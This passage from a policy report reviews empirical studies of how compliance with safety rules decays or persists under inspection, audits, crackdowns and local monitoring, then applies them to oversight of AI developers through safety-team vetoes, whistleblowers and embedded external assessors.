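Organisations may also separate a formal policy from their daily work as soon as they adopt it. Sociologists call this decoupling. Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the outside world expects them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation without the expected policy looks negligent and may lose support, but the policy may be a nuisance to the people doing the work. So the organisation keeps the policy, lets staff work as they see fit and avoids looking too closely, trusting that professionals act in good faith.

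A policy can fail to match practice without anyone lying. The safety officer who writes the policy and the engineer who does the work may never discuss whether the policy describes the work. If the policy exists to satisfy a legal mandate, the result is paper compliance.

Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where staff carry out the policy but doing so contributes little to its purpose. The invented developer might run every biological test in its framework on time and keep complete logs, and an inspector would find full compliance, even though the test questions don't reveal whether the model would help a real attacker.

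Bromley and Powell expected the gap between means and ends to become more common as outsiders demand more evidence of what organisations do. Such demands make it harder to adopt a policy and then ignore it, but they don't improve the policy. Monitoring can thus get people to carry out a practice without making anyone safer, and it can take up time staff might have spent on something more useful.

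### Ontario's surgical checklist

In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, after hospitals introduced a 19-item surgical checklist developed by the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams go through the checklist with each patient. Hospitals around the world adopted it.

The Canadian province of Ontario came close to making such checklists compulsory. From July 2010 its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, though not to use one. The prospect of publication was enough to make hospitals adopt checklists. All 101 hospitals in the later analysis had one by September 2010, and 37 of them had started in April alone.

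Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They asked all 133 surgical hospitals when they had introduced the checklist, and 130 answered. Merging sites that shared records and dropping hospitals with no operations in the period left 101. For each one, they compared three months of surgery before the checklist with three months after it, leaving out the three months on either side of the change. The data covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, and they adjusted for differences in the patients and the type of surgery.

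Hospitals reported 92 per cent compliance with the checklist between April and June 2010 and at least 98 per cent after that, but outcomes barely changed. A coordinator at the hospital, often an operating-room nurse, typically recorded whether the team had completed the checklist.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues: deaths in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Haynes and colleagues: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
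| Ontario: deaths, all patients | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: deaths, inpatients only | 1.71% | 1.58% |
| Ontario: deaths, emergency operations | 4.51% | 4.12% |
| Ontario: complications, all patients | 3.86% | 3.82% |

None of the Ontario differences in the table was statistically significant. Deaths fell slightly, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. That range is hard to reconcile with the roughly 40 per cent reduction in the risk of death that a pooled analysis of three earlier studies had found. Ontario's large share of day surgery, where few patients die, does not explain the discrepancy. Its inpatients also benefited little, although they died at about the same rate as the patients in the earlier study had before the checklist.

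The main reply to the study was that the researchers could not see what happened in the operating room. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the accompanying editorial, and The Hospitalist reported his remarks in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A letter in Robblee, Weiser and colleagues (2014), *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, discussed his emphasis on diligence. A box ticked for each operation can't show whether the surgeon stopped to listen or whether a nurse read the items to a team busy with something else.

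Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor adherence might explain their result. They cited a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77 per cent among patients whose teams completed the list, but did not fall among those whose teams completed part of it or none. But teams are probably most likely to skip a checklist when a patient is in immediate danger, so the sickest patients would be less likely to have a completed one. The researchers thought this probably explained much of the difference.

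Half-hearted use may not fully explain the Ontario results. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the original gains came even though teams didn't complete every item. Some commentators credited those gains more to a change in culture than to the checklist itself. If reluctance was the problem in Ontario, hospitals that adopted the checklist early might have done better than those that waited for the deadline. Urbach and colleagues found no such difference, although the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm. They also suspected that the early studies had overstated the benefit. Those studies had no control group, and people may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching.

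Ontario's teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, which would be a gap between policy and practice. Or they may have done the checks properly but saved few lives by doing so, which would be a gap between means and ends. The official compliance figures would look the same in either case, and telling the two apart would have required observers in operating rooms.

Erosion is an unlikely explanation. The researchers measured outcomes between three and six months after each hospital adopted the checklist, which left little time for a sound practice to decay. If teams did the checks only as a formality, they probably did so from the start. The province's figures do show how little self-reported compliance can reveal. In the first half of 2013 almost all of the large community hospitals still reported 99 or 100 per cent compliance, and a slow decline in how carefully teams used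 the list would not have changed those numbers.

### Hand washing with and without a badge

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) comes much closer to measuring erosion. It followed hand hygiene in 71 American hospital units for years without relying on self-reports, although hand hygiene was a professional standard rather than a new legal duty. The units had given staff radio badges, and the system recorded when a caregiver entered a patient's room and whether they used the soap or sanitiser dispenser. Managers could see each person's results.

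The data cover 42 hospitals, more than 5,200 caregivers and about 20 million occasions for hand cleaning between February 2010 and August 2013. Units switched on the badges at different times over three years. Staats and colleagues explained in a conference summary that this let them separate the effect of the badges from general trends and public campaigns. The badges couldn't record individuals before they were switched on or after staff stopped wearing them, so the researchers compared daily dispenser uses per bed.

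Before the badges, people used the dispensers 28.4 times per bed per day. At launch, use rose 62 per cent to 46, while workers without badges showed no change, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Use kept rising until month 20 and then declined, and three years after launch it was back to the level of the first month. If people had only been reacting to the novelty of the badges, use should have started falling much sooner.

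Hand washing slipped while the monitoring was still running. The decline was slow, and the researchers calculated that at that pace hand washing would take ten years to return to its starting level. That is a long extrapolation from three and a half years of data. The later data also come from fewer units, because only those that had switched on the badges early could supply a third year.

Perhaps staff learned that missing a hand wash had no consequences, much as the firm in the learning model learned that it wouldn't be inspected. The researchers couldn't test this because they never visited the hospitals and didn't know what managers did with the data, as RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports. Some managers may have spoken to staff who scored badly, and others may never have opened the reports. The only hint is that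 the badges helped most in units where compliance had already been higher, which the researchers took as a sign of stronger norms.

Some hospitals stopped using the badges but kept counting dispenser use, so the researchers could measure hand washing afterwards. It fell below its level before the badges arrived. One would expect a return to that level if the effect had simply worn off, or continued high rates if staff had formed a habit.

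Accounts differ on how far use fell below its level before the programme. UCLA Anderson Review reports that dispenser uses per bed per day fell 19 per cent, from 35 before the programme to 28.4 after it ended. (The whole sample also started at 28.4, but that figure describes a different group of units.) RFID Journal reports a far smaller drop in estimated compliance, from about 46 per cent to 44 per cent. The sources also disagree on whether nine or 12 units stopped the programme. With so few units, the direction of the change is better established than its size.

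The researchers suggest that monitoring crowded out caregivers' original motive for washing their hands, which was to protect patients. On this account, once caregivers wore the badges, they came to wash because the system was recording them, and when the recording stopped, the older motive didn't return at once. Staff may also have taken the removal of the badges as a sign that management no longer cared. Dai acknowledged in *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, that the team had no data on the underlying psychology.

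Tight budgets could also explain the decline in hand washing. Hospitals typically dropped the badges after about a year, when the budget ran out, according to RFID Journal. A hospital that is short of money may also cut nurses or postpone training, and either could reduce hand washing without any change in motivation. The programme's staggered start guards against mistakes in estimating the effect of switching the badges on, but hospitals chose when to switch them off. To separate crowding out from other problems at the hospital, researchers would have to decide at random which units lose their badges.

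## What happens when enforcement is cut, and how long does an inspection's effect last?

The hospitals in the hand-washing study chose when to stop using their badges. In a cleaner test, enforcement would fall for a reason unrelated to compliance. This happened in Oregon in February 2003, when budget cuts led the state to lay off 35 per cent of the state police troopers who patrolled its roads.

### Fewer troopers on Oregon's roads

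In *Life and Death in the Fast Lane*, DeAngelo and Hansen (2014) used the layoff to avoid a problem in most research on policing. Governments tend to put more police where there is more trouble, so a simple comparison can make police look useless or even harmful. But Oregon cut troopers because it was short of money, and its traffic laws stayed the same.

Troopers issued far fewer citations after the layoff, and road injuries and deaths rose significantly. To check whether something else had made driving more dangerous that year, the researchers compared Oregon with places that had kept their police. They chose one comparison group by geography and another by using a statistical method to find the best match in the data. Both gave similar results, so a regional or national cause, such as cheaper petrol, is unlikely to explain the increase. A change specific to Oregon in the same months would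 be harder to rule out. The researchers estimated that spending about $309,000 on state police would prevent one highway death.

Drivers probably took more risks because they expected to get away with them, but troopers also take drunk drivers off the road and help at crashes. Slower help could turn some injuries into deaths, though it would not explain a rise in injuries. The layoff was also sudden and public, so drivers did not need to go through a series of quiet periods before adjusting, unlike the firm in the learning model.

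Most of the troopers kept their jobs, so the case shows that even a partial cut in enforcement can do harm. Citations fell while the roads became more dangerous, so citation counts were as poor a guide to behaviour as the EPA's official compliance rates.

### A duty to publish, and no fines

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials, meaning the companies, universities or other bodies responsible for them, to post the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The results are due within a year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. Missing results can endanger patients. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* reports that SmithKline Beecham concealed findings that its antidepressant paroxetine didn't help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts among them.

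Congress passed the law in 2007, but a detailed rule on which trials it covered took effect only in 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers every trial the researchers could identify as due to report results by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of the 4,209 trials on time (40.9 per cent), and 63.8 per cent when late reports are included. The researchers calculated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that it had imposed any or taken any other enforcement action under the reporting rule.

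The expected penalty was therefore apparently zero, yet two in five trials met the deadline. After adjustment for other differences between the trials, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government. The most experienced sponsors had nearly 12 times the odds of the least experienced. DeVito and colleagues thought that experience and good internal procedures might help, which suggests that some sponsors failed because nobody was in charge of reporting. The US government's trials did worst, with 31.4 per cent reported on time.

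Overdue trial results were more likely to stay unreported when the sponsor was a company than when results were overdue from other sponsors. One possible explanation is that companies have a system for posting results but occasionally withhold some on purpose, although the data can't show motives.

These figures are better evidence of weak adoption than of erosion. The researchers tracked compliance every month from March 2018, and the share of trials reported on time had levelled off by July that year. Earlier studies had found lower rates, but they included trials that the law didn't cover.

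In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 per cent of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the website. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, by the transparency campaign group TranspariMED, gives a lower figure of 21.5 per cent from an independent tracker. Both are below the 36.2 per cent that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019, but some of the improvement may simply be due to the passage of time. A sponsor that posted its results three years late would have counted as missing in 2019 and as having reported in 2026. The newer figures also don't measure how many sponsors met the deadline.

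The gap between the two estimates for 2026 reflects a weakness in the law. Anyone can see online that a trial's results are missing, but whether the sponsor had to post them can depend on information that isn't public. According to TranspariMED, FDA staff have to search the files on each trial to decide whether the law applies, which makes enforcement slow.

The FDA has mostly relied on warnings. It told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that its goal was voluntary compliance "without having to resort to legal action". As of April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists no penalty for any of the eight formal notices. When a campaign group petitioned for tougher enforcement, the FDA agreed to publish its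 preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

The warnings did get some companies to post their results. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first formal notice in 2021, added its results to the website only after the FDA threatened it with fines, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Ocugen, which received a notice in 2022, complied within the 30 days it was given. Both companies evidently could report, and a letter addressed to them was enough to get them to do it. But the FDA had sent only eight such letters in five years, and thousands of trials had no posted results.

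On 30 March 2026 the agency tried an approach that took less work. It used an automated search to find trials that the law probably covered, then messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, leaving them to check whether the law applied. Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, had recommended this approach and expected hundreds of missing results to appear. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

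No sponsor had paid a fine when The Good Men Project's article appeared, and the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion by the tracker's estimate. DeVito told the reporter he feared the March messages would be a one-off. Whether a one-off would matter depends on how long people keep complying after a single check.

### One random visit to a dangerous workplace

Inspectors usually go where something has gone wrong, which makes their effect hard to measure. A factory that has just had its worst year for injuries will probably have a better one next year, whether or not an inspector visits. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random.

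The inspections took place in industries with high injury rates. The researchers compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injuries fall by 9.4 per cent (with a wide range of uncertainty, roughly 2 to 16 per cent) and the cost of injuries fall by 26 per cent (roughly 8 to 40 per cent). The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

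The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so an employer could have improved them by discouraging staff from claiming. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding only those would have reduced the number of claims proportionally more than their cost. The estimates instead show a larger proportional fall in cost.

The improvement is an average over the four years after an inspection, so the effect could have been large at first and then shrunk. Even so, a single inspection improved safety for much longer than a few weeks. One likely reason is that an inspector can order an employer to fix a hazard. Once the employer puts a guard on a saw, it keeps protecting workers even if everyone forgets the inspection. Removing the guard would take effort and repeat a violation the agency had already recorded.

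The study measured the effect of adding one inspection in a state that continued to inspect. Employers that had just been inspected knew that another visit was possible. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if California abolished its inspectorate but kept its safety rules.

### What remains after a crackdown

Police crackdowns come closer to that situation, because they end. Sherman (1990), in *Police Crackdowns*, reviewed 18 cases in which police suddenly increased their presence or their use of sanctions against particular offences or in particular places. He distinguished initial deterrence, the fall in offending during the crackdown, from residual deterrence, any reduction that continues after normal policing resumes.

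Fifteen of the 18 crackdowns appeared to deter offenders at first. In most of the long ones, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes even while the extra policing continued. But after some of the crackdowns ended, offending stayed lower for a while.

Sherman explained both patterns by what offenders know about their risk of being caught. When a crackdown begins, they may overestimate that risk, and over the following weeks they find out that it is lower than they feared. When the crackdown ends, nobody tells them, so they remain cautious until they learn from experience that the risk has fallen. The police can therefore get some deterrence after a crackdown ends, as long as they end it before offenders have worked out the true risk.

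He recommended short crackdowns that move unpredictably from one target to another. Suppose a team deters an offence during the two weeks it spends in a district and for two weeks after it leaves. It could then keep offending down in two districts by alternating between them. If it stayed in one for six months, offenders there would learn how to avoid it, and the other district would have no enforcement.

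The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from California's workplaces. Sherman compared case studies that used different methods, and police often launch a crackdown when crime is unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The cases are more convincing evidence that a crackdown's effect fades, because a natural fall in crime would not explain why offending rose again while the police were still there.

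### Five years after a tax audit

Advani, Elming and Shaw, in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied a British programme that picked tax returns for audit at random, using data on more than 53,000 returns. Audited people went on to report more tax than comparable people who had not been audited, and the difference lasted at least five years.

Only taxpayers whose returns contained errors changed what they reported. For this group, better reporting in later years brought in 60 to 65 per cent of the total revenue from auditing, or roughly £1,500 to £1,900 for every £1,000 that auditors recovered directly. A tax office that judged audits only by the money recovered immediately would do too few of them.

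The improvement in reporting after an audit lasted longer for stable kinds of income than for income that varies from year to year. Fear of another audit could explain the better reporting, but not this difference. If an audit simply made people think that audits were common, they should have become equally careful about both kinds of income.

The researchers concluded that the audit worked mainly by giving the tax office information. Suppose an auditor establishes that a retired teacher has a pension of £20,000. If she reports £12,000 two years later, the drop will look suspicious, because pensions rarely fall. But a self-employed plumber whose audited income was £40,000 can report £30,000 two years later and blame a bad year. The tax office's information about the plumber goes out of date, so he can gradually go back to under-reporting.

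This explanation gives regulators a reason to record how a company works when they inspect it. A threatening letter can make people fear an audit, but it doesn't tell the tax office what they earn. Similarly, if an inspection ended with only a general warning, a later inspector would have no record to compare the company's next report with.

### Soap dispensers in West Bengal

The best evidence that a practice can outlast both monitoring and rewards comes from an experiment with households in rural India. In *Rational Habit Formation*, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) built soap dispensers with a sensor that recorded the time of each use, so they didn't have to ask families how often they washed their hands, which people tend to overstate.

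The researchers gave dispensers to randomly chosen households. Some received only the dispenser, others also received regular reports on their own use of it, and a third group received the reports and rewards for washing every day. Both the reports and the rewards increased hand washing compared with the dispenser alone. After the researchers stopped providing them, the families who had received them still washed more often than the families who never had.

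The researchers also told some households that monitoring would begin later, and those households started washing more before it did. They would have had little reason to start early unless washing now made it easier to wash later. The researchers took this as evidence that people knew they were forming a habit and wanted to build it up before monitoring began.

In the American hospitals, by contrast, hand washing fell below its original level after staff stopped wearing badges. Several differences between the two settings could explain this. A parent who washes before a meal protects her own children, does it at the same place and time each day, and has the dispenser in front of her as a reminder. A nurse has to wash dozens of times in a shift, often while hurrying to the next patient. The families may also have seen the reports as help, whereas hospital staff knew that their managers could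 read theirs.

The Indian study followed families for only months after the reports and rewards ended, so it doesn't show whether the habit would last for years. The families also had no legal duty to comply. But the study does show that the effects of monitoring can last after it ends, which neither the deterrence model nor the hospital results would suggest.

### Why some effects last

The studies measured different things, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable. Their durations still differ enough to need explaining.

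| Study | What authorities or researchers did | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAngelo and Hansen | Oregon laid off 35% of road troopers | Far fewer citations; more injuries and deaths | Not a test of lasting deterrence |
| DeVito and colleagues | The FDA had the power to fine late sponsors but did not use it | 40.9% of trials reported on time, 63.8% at any time | On-time share flat from July 2018 to September 2019 |
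| Levine and colleagues | California inspected workplaces once, at random | 9.4% fewer injuries; 26% lower injury costs | Average over four years |
| Sherman | Police began and ended crackdowns | Initial deterrence in 15 of 18 cases | Often faded during the crackdown; sometimes outlasted it |
| Advani and colleagues | Britain audited tax returns at random | More tax reported by people whose returns had errors | At least five years, longer for stable income |
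| Hussam and colleagues | Researchers monitored and rewarded hand washing, then stopped | More washing than with a dispenser alone | Continued after monitoring and rewards ended; followed for months |

The effects seem to last longest when a check produced something that remained afterward. The workplace inspection could lead to a repaired machine, the audit created a record of someone's income, and the reports on soap use helped form a habit. After a crackdown, people only remembered the risk of being punished, and that memory fades as they go unpunished.

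A practice probably becomes a habit only if people repeat it often and in the same setting. Habit would do less for clinical trial reporting, which a small sponsor might face once in several years. A reminder shortly before the deadline may help such a sponsor more than an inspection long before it. Large sponsors can make reporting routine by assigning it to a permanent employee, which may be why they did so much better.

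When checks stop, the temptation to abandon a safety practice depends on how much time, effort or money it still takes. Handwashing takes seconds if soap is within reach, and a machine guard takes little further effort or money once installed. A driver, by contrast, can save time by speeding on every trip. If a practice remains as burdensome as it was at first, people have a reason to abandon it each time.

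An authority can renew the threat of punishment more easily when violations are visible. The tax office could compare this year's pension with last year's, and the FDA could search a public website for missing results. But someone still has to punish violations, because visibility alone doesn't ensure compliance. Anyone could see for years that results were missing, and many sponsors still didn't post them.

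The chance of another check probably helps sustain several of the longer effects. Californian employers and British taxpayers were still subject to inspection or audit, and offenders couldn't be sure that a crackdown had ended. Oregon's drivers, by contrast, knew there were fewer troopers. None of the studies varied this chance while keeping the practice and its cost the same, so they can't show how much of the persistence depends on it. Researchers could measure this by having similar firms inspected once and then telling a random half that no inspector would return for five years.

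If an inspection led the invented AI developer to install software that automatically logs every test, the logs would probably survive for years, as a machine guard does. They would also give the next inspector a record to compare with later releases. But before each launch, the company would have to decide again how many tests to run and whether to wait for the results. A delay could cost millions each time, and that cost would not fall with repetition. The effect of a single inspection on these decisions would more likely fade, like that of a police crackdown, as managers learned that nobody was coming back and became less careful.

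## Why does it matter who does the checking?

An inspector who visits a company every few years sees little of what happens there between visits. The people who work there see far more, just as villagers who share a forest or a fishing ground see more of how it is used than an occasional visitor would. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how such communities stop their members from taking too much. Standard theory predicted that they would fail, because a villager who cuts an extra load of firewood keeps all of it while everyone shares the damage. In *Crowding out Citizenship* (2000), Ostrom objected that this theory led policy analysts to presume that outside authorities had to solve every such problem.

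Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book, *Governing the Commons*, described what long-lasting arrangements for shared resources had in common. The monitors were usually users of the resource or people who answered to the users. Sanctions were graduated, with small penalties for first or minor offences and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. Ostrom had earlier studied cities, where penalties are high because the authorities catch few offenders. According to Forests News' *institutions should facilitate local forest governance*, that work did not prepare her for the low penalties she found in forests. Villagers who broke a rule were more likely to face their neighbours' disapproval than a heavy fine.

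Mild sanctions can work partly because frequent detection raises the expected penalty. A $500 fine with a 2 per cent chance of detection costs an offender $10 on average. So does a $20 fine with a 50 per cent chance of detection, which is plausible if neighbours are in the forest every day. Villagers can afford to pay $20, and their neighbours are more likely to demand it than a larger sum. If neighbours notice half of all violations, few people will have the long run of quiet periods that led the firm in the learning model to stop complying.

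Local enforcement still needs some support from the state. One of Ostrom's principles is that the government should recognise the users' right to make their own rules. Seminar's *Governing the commons* explains that without this recognition, a polluting industry can turn to the government to bypass or overturn those rules.

### Do guarded forests grow back?

Gibson, Williams and Ostrom tested whether communities need regular monitoring and sanctioning to manage a forest well. They used an international research network's data on 178 groups of forest users. They classified each group as enforcing its rules never, occasionally, seasonally or all year round, and relied on the group's own assessment of how its forest had changed. In one comparison of 138 cases, enforcement and forest condition were either both high or both low in 93. The pattern held whether or not the groups cooperated a lot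 in other ways.

But among groups with meetings and officials, the link was weak and not statistically significant. A regression that accounted for several factors at once covered only 71 cases and was inconclusive.

Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), in *Forest commons and local enforcement*, used the same network's data on 152 forests in nine countries. Interviews with local users, forest guards and forestry specialists indicated that over the previous five years 47 per cent of the forests had degraded, 37 per cent had regenerated and the rest had not changed. They scored local enforcement from 0 (none) to 5 (strict) and allowed for other influences, such as forest size and the number of users.

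Forests that supplied much of their users' firewood had a predicted chance of regeneration of more than 60 per cent with strict local enforcement, and less than 20 per cent with none. Without enforcement, forests with higher commercial value were less likely to regenerate. With strict enforcement, the chance of regeneration rose with commercial value and fell only among the most valuable forests. Large forests did worse than small ones, and Chhatre and Agrawal pointed out that a small group would struggle to monitor more than 5,000 hectares.

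Neither study proves that enforcement made the forests healthier. Villagers with a thriving forest have more to protect, so they may be more willing to patrol it. Gibson and colleagues raised this problem but said they couldn't resolve it because researchers had revisited few of the sites. Chhatre and Agrawal's scale measured "successful" enforcement, so people may have rated enforcement more highly because they saw their forest recovering. Both studies also used the same network's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate samples.

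In *Institutional diversity and local forest governance*, Andersson, Benavides and León (2014) found that forests in 200 rural Bolivian communities were in better condition where local users did more to govern them. *Drivers of reforestation in human-dominated forests* linked regrowth in 55 Nepalese forests to local monitoring and to the type of ownership. But local monitoring may not be necessary everywhere. *Local rulemaking, enforcement and compliance in state-owned forest commons* (2017) suggests that in some places local rule-making or other arrangements may work about as well as local rule-making combined with local monitoring.

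Researchers could settle the question of cause by paying for patrols in randomly chosen communities and comparing their forests with those of the other communities several years later.

### A weak rule from outside

In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) ran an experiment comparing an outside rule with local discussion. They paid 112 people in three rural areas of Colombia to play a game about sharing a forest, a problem most of them knew from daily life.

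The players sat in groups of eight. In each round, each player privately chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting more usually earned the player more, but it also eroded the soil and polluted the water that the whole group used, which reduced everyone's earnings. The group earned the most if each player spent one month collecting. If all eight considered only their own earnings, each would spend six months collecting and earn about a quarter as much.

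For the first eight to 11 rounds, players couldn't talk and there was no rule. Then the researchers let nine groups talk for three minutes between rounds. Those players still chose in private and couldn't threaten or pay each other. The other five groups still couldn't talk, but they faced a rule against taking more than one month. Each player had a one-in-16 chance of being inspected in each round, and an inspected player who had broken the rule lost 100 points for every extra month. The expected penalty was 6.25 points per extra month, too little to make obeying the rule the most profitable choice. In theory, it should still have led selfish players to take five months each instead of six.

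| Rounds | Months per player, groups with the rule | Months per player, groups that talked | Pesos per player per round, groups with the rule | Pesos per player per round, groups that talked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three before the change | 4.13 | 4.40 | 403 | 369 |
| First three after the change | 2.60 | 3.70 | 537 | 455 |
| Last three after the change | 4.13 | 3.54 | 366 | 470 |

In the first round under the rule, players took less than two months on average. They then learned how rarely anyone paid a penalty and saw from the group totals that others were breaking the rule too. By rounds seven to nine, their average had returned to the pre-rule level of 4.13 months. The groups that talked improved less at first but kept their improvement.

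If the researchers had stopped after three rounds, the rule would have looked better than talking. Even over all nine rounds, the groups with the rule took slightly less on average, at 3.40 months compared with 3.53. Only the trend showed that the rule had stopped working. Players under the rule ended up earning less than before it was introduced, though the difference was marginally significant.

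Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the rule had crowded out concern for the group. They measured this concern by how far a player's choice fell short of the most profitable one, given what the others had taken. Under the rule, this gap shrank from 3.53 months to 1.66, while in the groups that talked it grew from 3.19 to 4.37.

Part of the change under the rule comes from how the researchers calculated the gap. They counted the expected fine as a cost, so the rule itself lowered the most profitable number of months to take. Suppose the other seven players take 33 months in total. The most profitable choice for the eighth is eight months without the rule, but only five or six with it. A player who takes four months both times would seem to have become more selfish, even though her behaviour hadn't changed. Crowding out is still a possible explanation, because something must have offset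 the fine's expected effect. But the players may have decided that the expected fine was too small to think about.

In one of the five groups with the rule, members moved further from the selfish choice than in the other four. At the end they earned 641 pesos each per round, compared with 296 in the other groups. The weak rule evidently doesn't always fail, but five groups are too few to show why it worked in one.

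The groups that could talk had no monitors or penalties, so their success is evidence for discussion rather than for local enforcement. No group had both the rule and the chance to talk, and the researchers wanted to test that combination next. It would be closer to conditions inside an AI developer, where a law applies and colleagues can discuss it.

### Auditors who need the factory's business

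Being close to a company can also compromise the person who checks it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must send the state regulator an audit every year, and each factory chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

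The existing system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could disqualify it for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

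The researchers had engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of factories under the existing system. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7 per cent of the factories as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors placed 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19 per cent there. A reading just below the limit presumably looked more believable than a very low one. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

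For about half of the 473 factories, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- The research team assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

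Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some of them also audited other factories under the old arrangement at the same time. These auditors reported higher pollution readings under the new arrangement than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest people taking the jobs.

The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction. Honest audits put them at the greatest risk of punishment, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about one in ten of the factories at least once.

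The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argued that the parts depended on each other. Auditors who were paid more could still take bribes if nobody repeated their measurements, and even with repeated measurements, a reputation for leniency would still win business if factories chose their auditors. The experiment also can't show whether the auditors would have stayed honest for ten years, or whether factories would eventually have started to bribe the engineers too.

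Illinois will require yearly audits of AI developers from 2028, and the developers will hire their own auditors, as companies did under the system that failed in Gujarat.

### Who could check an AI developer from inside?

A developer's safety staff can see almost everything that matters, including which tests the team planned, which it ran and who asked for more time. If the company also lets them stop a release, they can penalize a lapse at once, without a court case. A short delay for a small lapse would work much like the graduated sanctions villagers use.

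Management can usually take away a safety team's veto. It can overrule the team, reassign its members or rewrite the procedure that gives them the veto, because California's SB 53 doesn't require a veto. Executives would find this harder if the safety staff could appeal to a body outside the launch team. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says outside assessors should take serious concerns to such oversight bodies, and gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples.

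The forest studies support giving a safety team a veto only indirectly. The space shuttle Challenger flew despite its engineers' objections, which is a reason not to rely on a veto. Safety staff who work on every release may notice a skipped test immediately but, like NASA's engineers, miss a slow decline in the standard they apply.

A whistleblower sees only what she has access to in her job, which may be one set of tests for one model. She can't stop a release herself, and her employer can still dismiss her, though SB 53's protection against retaliation makes that riskier for the company. She also has fewer mild ways to respond than a villager, who can scold a neighbour in the forest. Her nearest equivalent is the company's anonymous reporting channel.

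None of the forest or audit studies tested whistleblowing. The California Attorney General's yearly figures on employees' disclosures will be hard to interpret, because a year without any could mean that developers complied, that staff were afraid to report, or that nobody outside the testing team knew what it had skipped.

Outside assessors could see much of what employees see while remaining independent. Charnock and colleagues describe an "embedded assessment", in which a developer gives independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as its own risk assessors, usually in its offices. On-site inspectors already do similar work in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

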